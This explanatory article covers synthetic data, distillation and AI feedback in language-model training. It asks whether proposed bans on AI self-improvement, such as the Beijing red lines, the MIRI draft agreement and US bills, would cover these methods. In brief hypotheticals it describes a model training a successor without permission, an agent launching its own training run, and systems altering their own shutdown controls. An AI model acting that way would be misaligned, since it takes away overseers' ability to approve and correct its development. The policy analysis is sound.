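# Synthetic data, distillation and AI feedback: do they count as AI improving AI?

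## What are synthetic data, distillation and AI feedback?

Synthetic data, distillation and AI feedback are three ways of using one AI model to train another. Synthetic data is training material that a model, rather than a person, has written or rewritten. In distillation, developers train a model to reproduce another model's outputs, or the probabilities behind those outputs. In AI feedback, a model gives scores or preferences that developers then use in training. All three are ordinary parts of building language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Several proposed bans would forbid AI systems from improving AI systems, which raises the question of whether the bans would cover these methods.

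The *teacher* is the model that produces the outputs, probabilities or judgements used in training. The *student* is the model that developers train on them. A student may be smaller than its teacher, the same size or larger, and it may be a later version of the same model.

### From raw text to a working model

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that convert text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training: pretraining, which runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and post-training, which shapes the resulting model for use.

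In pretraining, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over every position t, where P is the probability the model gives to token xₜ after the tokens before it. The penalty for each token is the negative of this logarithm. If a text contains "twelve squared is 144" and the model gives "144" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. At a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.7. The chip maker NVIDIA pretrained the model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but follows requests poorly.

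Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. The training calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of text to copy. The model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical score called a reward, and the algorithm makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. In the version that NVIDIA used for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the model makes 16 attempts at each task, and each reward is compared with the group average. If 4 attempts are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the average is 0.25. The right attempts are then 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, and the algorithm uses these differences to adjust the model's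 weights. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the task provides no signal for adjusting the weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes more generally that reinforcement learning reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce one that it never makes.

A program can supply the reward for tasks with a checkable answer. For qualities such as politeness or clarity, developers have long relied on human feedback. In the procedure that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. The reward model then scores the student's attempts.

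### One problem, four roles

A teacher can enter this process at four points, which one mathematics problem can illustrate. How many positive divisors does 360 have? Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, every divisor has zero to three factors of 2, zero to two factors of 3, and zero or one factor of 5. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 divisors. A typical mistake is to multiply the exponents, 3 × 2 × 1, and answer 6.

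In the simplest case, a model writes both the problem and a worked solution. Developers add the text to the fine-tuning set, and the student practises predicting it token by token, as it would with a page from a human textbook. Often developers already have the problem and want only the solution. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA kept its earlier problem sets and generated new solutions in mathematics and science with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, wrote the mathematical proofs and the competitive-programming solutions. The solution can also come first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alters a known solution and then has a model write the question that the altered solution would answer.

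A teacher can instead supply probabilities for the next token. For example, after "the number of divisors is (3", the teacher might give "+" a probability of 0.95 and "×" only 0.03, while the student gives them 0.40 and 0.55. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives the student more information at each position than a worked solution, which shows which token came next but not how likely the alternatives were.

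Either model can write the text on which their probabilities are compared. In on-policy distillation, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) uses in its experiments, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. If the student writes "(3 × 2 × 1)", the teacher's low probability for the first "×" shows where the mistake is. Van Duijn and colleagues justify the extra work by pointing out that a student trained only to continue its teacher's sentences must continue its own once in use, and these contain mistakes that the teacher's did not.

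NVIDIA used both forms. It first trained Nemotron 3.5 Super to match a larger base model's probabilities on a trillion tokens, and near the end of post-training it ran on-policy distillation from several specialist teachers. Both forms require access to the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell a model over the internet commonly withhold. A developer who can see only the teacher's text has to train on that text instead. Synthetic data and distillation then overlap, because the teacher's solutions are synthetic data and training on them is distillation.

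The third contribution is a score for the student's own answer. If the student answers "6", a short program can compare this with the known answer, 24, and return a reward of 0. That program is a *verifier*, a check whose result does not depend on any model's assessment. Unit tests for software and proof checkers for formal mathematics are verifiers too. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reserve the word for checks that can never accept a wrong answer, and a set of unit tests can easily accept one. A *judge* is a model that scores or ranks answers by its own assessment.

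Answers can be scored by a programmatic check or by a judge model, but only the judge is a second model acting as a teacher. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of the language model Mellum 2 chose programmatic checks because every task in their training set allowed one, which avoided the noise of a trained reward model. NVIDIA used both methods to train its specialist teacher for reasoning. Programs ran the code answers against tests, while the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the answers in mathematics and science. A judge is useful partly because it can accept "two dozen" when the expected answer is "24", which a plain comparison would reject. Deciding whether two expressions mean the same thing leaves a judge far less room for opinion than marking an essay.

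Finally, a teacher can compare two answers and label the better one. Suppose one solution reaches 24 by listing every divisor and another by factorising. A verifier gives both full marks, but the teacher might rate the second higher because it is shorter and easier to generalise. With enough of these preference labels, developers can train a reward model or train the student directly on the labelled pairs using direct preference optimisation.

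Preference labels can be produced in different ways, as they were for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a GPT model judged 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs. For another 125,000, the developers paired an answer from a model with 32 billion weights with one from a model with 0.6 billion, and made it a rule to label the larger model's answer as better, without having any model compare the two.

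### One attempt or many

*Pass@1* and *pass@k* measure a student model's ability in different ways, and training can improve one without the other. Pass@1 is the share of problems the model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose two models attempt 100 problems. The first has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The second always solves the same 20 problems and none of the others. Both have a pass@1 of 20%. With eight attempts per problem, the second model still solves only 20. The first fails a given problem all eight times with probability 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so its pass@8 is about 83%. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the general formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for the chance of solving a problem at least once in k independent attempts, where p is the chance of success on each attempt.

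Nobody knows p, and substituting an estimate for it in that expression gives a biased result, as simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm. Researchers therefore sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include a correct one. This chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces this estimator to OpenAI's paper on its Codex programming model. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, the estimator gives a pass@5 of 78%, while substituting 2/10 for p in the original expression gives 67%.

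The first model in the example is a promising candidate for reinforcement learning because it already produces correct solutions to every problem, though rarely, and a verifier can pick them out for reinforcement. The second model has produced no correct solutions to 80 of the problems, so those solutions have to come from elsewhere, such as a teacher.

### Taking part and adding capability

In each of the four roles, one model's output changes another model's weights, which counts as AI improving AI under some definitions. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system "participates in modifying itself", keeps the changes and continues from the revised version. A model seems to meet this definition if it repeatedly generates solutions, has a program discard the wrong ones and trains on the rest. *From AGI to ASI*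 (2026) also says that weak, non-autonomous improvement loops are arguably already operating.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, sets a much higher standard, requiring a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote that AI had not yet met it. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article from the same month, reports that many observers stressed the gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the whole effort.

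Kimi K3 wrote solutions used to train Nemotron 3.5 Super, but NVIDIA's report presents the rest of the process as the developers' decisions. They chose Kimi K3 to replace an earlier teacher and removed every reasoning response shorter than 5,000 tokens. In the first round of on-policy distillation, they gave 35% of the prompts to the teacher for agentic tasks, 25% to the one for reasoning, 20% to the one for chat and 15% to the one for using tools on images. Training on synthetic data is also ordinary practice. According to *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, well-known model families such as Llama 3.1, Phi 3 and Claude 3 already relied on it by 2024.

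Human direction is becoming a less reliable test of whether AI is improving AI, however, because people are doing less of the work. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. In one safety research project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, while Claude agents designed every experiment. Those human contributions are real, but a test based on them would need a threshold for how much human direction is enough.

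Much of the confusion comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether an AI took part in the training, which we can answer from the training records because they show which model wrote the solutions, supplied the probabilities or gave the scores. The second is whether the result is more capable than what existed before, which we can answer only by measuring it against a baseline.

An AI's involvement in training is neither necessary nor sufficient for new capability. Much distillation aims only to produce a small student model that retains most of a large teacher's skill at a fraction of the running cost, which adds no new capability. A developer can also produce new capability without a teacher by pretraining a larger model on more human text. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that the ability to generate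 one's own training data does not by itself establish any mechanism of improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that a growing AI share in development does not demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

A clear gain in capability does not by itself show that AI has become better at producing further gains. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Researchers tested the final system beyond the tasks used to develop it in 90% of the studies, but audited two or more reruns of the whole loop in only 22%. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 compared an earlier procedure with a later one from the same starting point and on the same budget.

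Whether a model is "more capable than what existed before" also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Nemotron 3.5 Super scores 51.78% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. That is higher than the score of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses about 4.6 times as many weights for each token. But Super's teachers included Ultra's base version, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and a set of specialists that NVIDIA had trained from an earlier checkpoint of Super itself. Beating Ultra on one test does not show that Super surpassed all of them.

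## What do proposed bans on AI self-improvement say about them?

Few of the proposals to ban or limit AI self-improvement mention synthetic data, distillation or AI feedback. Most refer to AI that can "improve itself" or to "recursive self-improvement", which leaves it unclear whether a model that writes training data for another model is doing either. The clearest exception is a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would restrict research into better ways of generating training data.

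### Red lines on AI improving AI

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so the red line covers a model that builds a successor as well as one that changes its own weights.

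The proposed bans do not mention synthetic data, distillation or AI feedback. On a plain reading, ordinary distillation is outside the red line because people approve it and help with it. NVIDIA's staff, for example, chose the teachers for Nemotron 3.5 Super and decided which of their solutions to keep. If a model did the same work without permission, it would cross the line even if the student only matched its teacher, because the red line covers new models with "similar" abilities. A harder case is a loop in which a model writes solutions and trains on those that pass a check, and which a developer starts once and leaves running for a hundred rounds. It is harder because the developer has approved the loop but has not looked at any of the individual rounds.

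In an online forum discussion of a red line on self-improvement, one participant asked whether AI companies had already crossed it. They use AI to write code, help design hardware, run evaluations and supply feedback for reinforcement learning, and the participant thought that even distillation could count as self-improvement. Limiting the red line to fully autonomous self-improvement would allow these practices. But a company could then comply by having a person rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, which might not slow the process much. A red line that also covered partly autonomous self-improvement would require measuring how autonomous a company's research is. The participant suggested drawing the line at a dangerous level of capability instead, using a benchmark of long real-world tasks such as running a small business.

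The campaign group ControlAI took a stricter position later in 2024. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, includes a condition against AIs improving other AIs. In that short form, the condition has no exception for training that people approve. A reader objected that it would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. One of the plan's authors replied that the policy applies only to "found systems", meaning AI systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. The author argued that this exempts most harmless software and makes the policy much less burdensome.

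The reader answered that nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, are found systems, because an optimisation algorithm sets their weights. This objection is correct for the three practices. All teacher and student language models are found systems, so the exemption does not help a developer who trains a student on a teacher's solutions.

The exemption separates verifiers from judges, because a judge model is a found system and a hand-written program that scores the student's answer is not. The student might learn the same thing from both scores, but only the judge's score would fall under the condition.

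### Undefined terms and banned traits in US bills

In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the plans from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

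The reported summary does not define recursive self-improvement or mention training data, distillation or AI feedback. The part about objectives and controls is easier to apply. A student model that learns mathematics from a teacher model's worked solutions, for example, is not rewriting its own shutdown controls. Whether that student is part of recursive self-improvement depends entirely on the missing definition. The largest companies would need permission for such training anyway, because the agency would license the training of frontier models regardless of where their data came from.

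Campaigners have used the term just as loosely. In Brakel (2026), *We must pressure AI companies*, the policy director of the Future of Life Institute called on countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe. The statement doesn't define the term, but its wording implies that companies are already using recursive self-improvement. That fits a broad definition better than Anthropic's strict one, which no AI had met by June.

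The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, takes another approach and bans systems based on what they can do. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in Reason that criticizes the bill, the text uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. The bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

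This wording puts the legal risk on whoever possesses the teacher model. Suppose a model can write and grade training problems well enough to replace a large team of human experts. If preparing training data is part of AI development, the model could arguably accelerate that development greatly. Possessing the model would then be illegal, even for a company that had never used it to train anything. A small student model that learned arithmetic from it would be legal as long as the student could not write and grade problems that well.

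A company could argue for a narrower reading, in which research and development means deciding what to try, running experiments and interpreting the results, and a model that writes solutions on request does none of these. This argument is more convincing for "automate", which suggests taking over the process, than for "greatly accelerate", because a model could greatly accelerate research by removing one slow step.

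Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models, and cites a press release in which the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason opposes the bill, but the quotation is still a problem for anyone who defends the narrow reading. The evidence on acceleration is less decisive. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason accepts that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly".

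Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to modify its own functions among the banned characteristics. Training a model on its own checked answers changes its weights, and so its behaviour. But usually the developer's training program makes the change, and the model only supplies the text. An agent that prepared the data and launched its own training run would fit the description much better.

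*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, does not mention synthetic data, distillation or AI feedback. But its definition of superintelligence includes a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions is one of the easier ways to modify a model. A base model might therefore count as superintelligence if such fine-tuning could quickly give it those capabilities.

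The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department has staff and rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. This threshold is based on computation, so the pause would apply whether a person or a model wrote the training text. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer unsure whether a teacher model had a banned characteristic would be taking a serious risk by using it.

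In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the new Congress. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which does not define recursive self-improvement.

### Limits on computation and research

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), would limit the size of training runs, so it does not depend on deciding what self-improvement is. It measures size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. The agreement would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither.

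A common rough estimate of the FLOP in a training run is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The estimate is the same whether a person or a model wrote the text. Distilling a teacher into a student with 8 billion weights, using a trillion tokens of the teacher's text, would take about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. That run would need approval, but it would be at about a twentieth of the prohibited level and about 1/200 of the level at which the Sanders and Casar pause begins. Fine-tuning the same student on a billion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and need no approval.

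The teacher's own computation is harder to classify. Producing text takes roughly 2 FLOP per weight for each token, so a teacher that uses 50 billion weights per token would need about 10²³ FLOP to write the trillion tokens, twice as much as the student's training. But the limits apply to training, and Scher and colleagues would have monitors first check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. A teacher writing solutions is an existing model being run, so monitors might see nothing unusual unless they traced where the text went.

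The draft is more explicit about a model that produces its own training material. Its definition of a training run includes self-play, in which a model learns from games or tasks against copies of itself, so a developer could not avoid the limits by arguing that the model had taught itself.

Limits on computation weaken over time because better algorithms and data let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues therefore add restrictions on research. These are set out in *Article VIII*, which appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The article restricts "improvements to the methods used to create frontier models" that would make models more capable or AI development more efficient. The draft defines those methods to include data generation and data curation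 (selecting and cleaning training text).

The agreement therefore covers synthetic data by name. By any ordinary reading it also covers distillation and AI feedback, since developers use both to create frontier models. But the article restricts improvements to these methods, not the use of known ones. A company could run a published distillation recipe on a small student model without doing any restricted research. If its engineers found a better way to filter the teacher's solutions, so that the student learned more from the same number of tokens, they would be doing restricted research even if they never trained a large model.

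The article also treats an improvement the same whether a person or an AI finds it. It would restrict a human researcher with a better filter, but not an AI that carried out a routine distillation below the limits. Its purpose is to stop models from becoming more capable by any route. As a rule against AI improving AI, it is both too broad and too narrow.

Much of the effect of *Article VIII* would depend on the officials who apply it. An international research-control division would sort restricted research into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and banned research, which they must prevent. The division could also interpret and change these categories. Governments would have to stop people from publishing, teaching or funding banned research, so a technical report on a new way to generate training data could be a violation.

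### Disclosure and delay

Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan proposed monitoring AI self-improvement without banning it. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by his office, Whitesides warned about what can happen when people "let machines train machines", which fairly describes distillation and AI feedback. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* page lists the bill, H.R. 10180, as introduced.

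The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) does not name any of the three practices, but its wording is broad enough to include them all. It covers agreements that let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, test frontier systems before release. A developer that signs one would have to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI "to facilitate or conduct research on or development of" the system. Using a model to write training solutions or score answers facilitates development.

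The agency could also ask for an estimate of how much of this use took place without human review, and for the method used to make the estimate. AI feedback would make that amount substantial. For Olmo 3, for example, a useful disclosure would have included how many of the preference pairs that a GPT model judged a person had also checked. But a developer that never signs a testing agreement would not have to disclose anything under the bill, and one that signs could still use as much synthetic data as it liked.

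*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that a company with a much stronger new model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Writing training data and grading answers are both help in the ordinary sense of the word, so the delay would apply to using the new model for either. The practices themselves would still be allowed, because the company could use its older models as teachers during the wait.

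The table sets out how each proposal would treat the three practices if officials gave its words their ordinary meaning.

| Proposal | Does it name the practices? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | No | Outside, as long as people approve and assist the training |
| *A Narrow Path* | Not in the basic condition | Inside, because a teacher model is a found system |
| MIRI draft agreement | Data generation and curation only | Use allowed within the computation limits; research into better methods restricted |
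| Khanna bill | Not in the reported summary | Unclear without a definition; training of frontier models needs a licence |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Not in the sponsors' summary | Depends on whether the teacher can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development |
| Whitesides and Harrigan bill | No | Inside a disclosure requirement, with no ban |
| Amodei's proposal | No | Delayed when the teacher is a new and much stronger model |

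### Definitions that lawmakers could borrow

Legislators who wanted to fill the gap in the Khanna bill or Casar's "skinny" bill would find that researchers disagree too. A July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers counts training on self-generated data as one kind of self-improvement. Under that definition, a ban would cover training a model on its own checked solutions, even once. It would not clearly cover distillation from another company's model, because the student did not generate the data. For example, Nemotron 3.5 Super learned from Kimi K3's solutions, which did not improve Kimi K3.

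Other researchers reserve the term for gains that lead to further gains, so that "recursive" distinguishes them from one-off improvements. By this definition, distilling a large model into a small one for use on phones does not qualify if the company stops there. Training a model on its own checked solutions may qualify, because if the improved model solves problems that the earlier version could not, those solutions can be used in the next round of training.

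The stricter definition would thus exclude most one-off uses of a teacher model but still cover some synthetic data. It would also be harder to enforce. An inspector can tell from training records whether a model trained on its own output, but showing that one gain led to another would require comparing successive versions under the same conditions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that even researchers who claim to have built a better improvement procedure seldom make that comparison.

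## Does distillation create capability or only move it?

Distillation began as a way of compressing models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) aimed to put the accuracy of a very large model, or of several models averaged together, into a model small enough to serve many users. Compression in this sense only moves a skill from one model to another, which by itself would give a ban on AI improving AI little reason to cover it. But the student can be much cheaper to run than its teacher, its developer may never have had access to the skill before, and the student can also pick up traits other than skill.

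### The teacher's probabilities as targets

Before a model gives probabilities, it computes a raw score z for every candidate answer. The probability of candidate i is then

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all the candidates and T is a number called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

The temperature matters because a good teacher usually assigns almost all the probability to one answer. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a teacher gives a handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. A student could learn from these probabilities that this particular 2 looks much more like a 3 than a 7, but they are too small to have much effect on training unless a higher temperature enlarges them.

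The student trains at the same high temperature and returns to a temperature of 1 afterwards. Its loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is a weighted average of two parts:

L = α × T² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ) + (1 − α) × (−ln s)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and the student's softened probabilities for candidate i, and s is the student's ordinary probability for the correct answer. The first part penalises disagreement with the teacher and the second penalises being wrong. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the second part, so α is usually well above one half. The factor T² keeps a higher temperature from weakening the teacher's influence on the student's weights.

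In the earlier problem of counting the divisors of 360, the text so far is "the number of divisors is (3". If only three tokens could come next, a temperature of 2 would change their probabilities as follows.

| Next token | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "+" | 0.95 | 0.756 | 0.40 | 0.396 |
| "×" | 0.03 | 0.134 | 0.55 | 0.464 |
| ")" | 0.02 | 0.110 | 0.05 | 0.140 |

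The disagreement with the teacher is −(0.756 ln 0.396 + 0.134 ln 0.464 + 0.110 ln 0.140), or about 1.02, and multiplying by T² = 4 gives 4.08. The correct token is "+", so the second part is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. With α = 0.9, the total loss is 0.9 × 4.08 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 3.76. Training then changes each of the student's raw scores in proportion to the gap between the teacher's and student's softened probabilities. The score for "+" rises, the score for "×" falls by almost as much, and the score for ")" barely changes.

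Hinton and colleagues tested this on a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained only on the correct labels made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors, which closed about nine-tenths of the gap.

They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After one correction to how readily it answered "3", the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. This is a nearly pure case of transfer, because only the teacher had seen 3s.

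### Learning from text

When a developer has only the teacher's written answers, the student is trained with the ordinary loss for predicting text. If the teacher wrote "+" in the example, the loss is 0.92, whatever probabilities the teacher gave to the other tokens. The student can still learn something about those probabilities from many answers to similar problems, because a teacher that gives "+" a probability of 0.95 will write something else about one time in twenty.

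*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) proposed on-policy distillation for language models, with the teacher scoring text that the student has written. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as

E[ Σₜ KL( p_S(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p_T(· | x, y₍<t₎) ) ].

Here x is the prompt, y is the student's response, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the response before position t. E is an average over many prompts and responses. KL(p_S ‖ p_T) is the sum over all candidate tokens of p_S ln(p_S/p_T), which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. In the divisor example at a temperature of 1, "+" contributes −0.35, "×" contributes 1.60 and ")" contributes 0.05, for a total of 1.30. The penalty therefore comes mainly from "×", the student's own likely mistake.

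On-policy distillation has matched reinforcement learning on reasoning tests at a fraction of the cost. The developers of the Qwen3 models reported this result, and Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* later replicated it. The method costs less partly because it provides more feedback. The teacher scores every token, while a verifier usually gives one score for a whole answer.

On-policy distillation is less suited to teaching a student something entirely new. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, show that the change to a token's score is proportional to the probability the student already gives it. If the student gives the right continuation a probability of one in a million, even a teacher that gives it a probability of one can hardly raise it in a single step. The method therefore mostly strengthens continuations to which the student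 already gives a reasonable probability. Training on the teacher's written solutions doesn't have this limit, because they can contain steps that the student would almost never have produced.

Armandpour and colleagues also compared the teacher's guidance with the change that would most increase the student's chance of a correct answer. The two matched more closely on the student's failed attempts than on its successful ones, but the match was weak in both cases. Some of the differences between teacher and student were only about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4".

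### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-known test of training on a teacher's text is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, on 804,745 samples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems with solutions, for which DeepSeek generated several attempts and kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing and translation, and some came from the training data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the six models.

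The table gives pass@1 scores, in per cent, for the teacher and some of the students. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The model in the last row had no teacher.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
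| Llama student, 70 billion weights | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

Every student scored below DeepSeek-R1 on every test. The gap is smaller against the model that generated the reasoning solutions, an earlier checkpoint of DeepSeek-R1. That checkpoint appears to have scored 74.0% on AIME, 1.4 points above the 32-billion-parameter student.

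For the last row, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps, using problems in mathematics, programming and science. The resulting model scored 25.6 points lower on AIME than the distilled model. DeepSeek concluded that small models do better by learning from a strong teacher, and that reinforcement learning on them takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. It also said that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

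The size of the gap depends on how well the developers run the reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (2025) reports a later run on the same base model that reached 50% on AIME, compared with DeepSeek's 47%, in half as many steps. A standard version of the algorithm reached only 30%. Even the 50% run left the model more than 22 points behind the distilled student.

The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek reported that post-training DeepSeek-R1 took about 147,000 GPU hours, including the work on its predecessor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This was in addition to pretraining a base model with 671 billion weights. The 32-billion-weight student benefited from all of this training without repeating it.

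### When a stronger teacher helps

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and measured each model's loss, or error in predicting text it had not seen. They fitted a formula in which the student's loss equals the teacher's loss plus a term for the student's failure to imitate the teacher, which shrinks as the student gets more weights and training text. According to the formula, a student with unlimited amounts of both would match its teacher, although some students in the experiments did better than their teachers.

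A stronger teacher lowers the first term but can raise the second, because its predictions are harder to imitate. Past a certain point the second effect is larger, so a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

Distillation was more efficient than ordinary pretraining only if the student's training budget was below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher already existed or had other uses. A developer who wanted a single small model and had no teacher would do better to use the whole budget to train that model directly. With enough text and computation, ordinary pretraining always matched distillation.

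This supports the view that distillation moves capability, because the student learned nothing from the teacher that it couldn't eventually have learned from the original text. But Busbridge and colleagues measured only how well models predict web text. Their result is weak evidence about a teacher like DeepSeek-R1, whose skill at long solutions came largely from reinforcement learning and may not be learnable from any amount of human text.

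In their experiments, the teacher's size and the amount of text it had trained on affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found that this holds only for text like the training text. They trained 24 teachers of different strengths and used each to help pretrain a student with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens. On 15 tests of knowledge and reasoning, a teacher of the student's own size that had trained on 300 billion tokens improved the student's results by 4.3%. A better teacher, with 8 billion weights and the same amount of training, improved them by only 2.8%. The larger teacher had also produced a 4.3% gain after training on just 30 billion tokens, so training it for longer made it less useful.

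The percentages are relative to a baseline score of about 40%, so the gap between the two teachers is only about 0.6 points. Two of Lu and Liu's models with 3.8 billion weights, trained on the same number of tokens but with different random seeds, differed by 0.7 points on the same tests, so the exact ranking of teachers could be noise. The broader finding is better supported, because the same pattern appeared when Lu and Liu measured how well the students predicted unfamiliar kinds of text. Developers can't assume that the strongest available teacher is the best choice.

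The teacher's capability is therefore a poor predictor of how much a student gains. A rule about AI improving AI that restricted only the most capable teachers might not cover some of the more useful ones.

### Whose capability rises?

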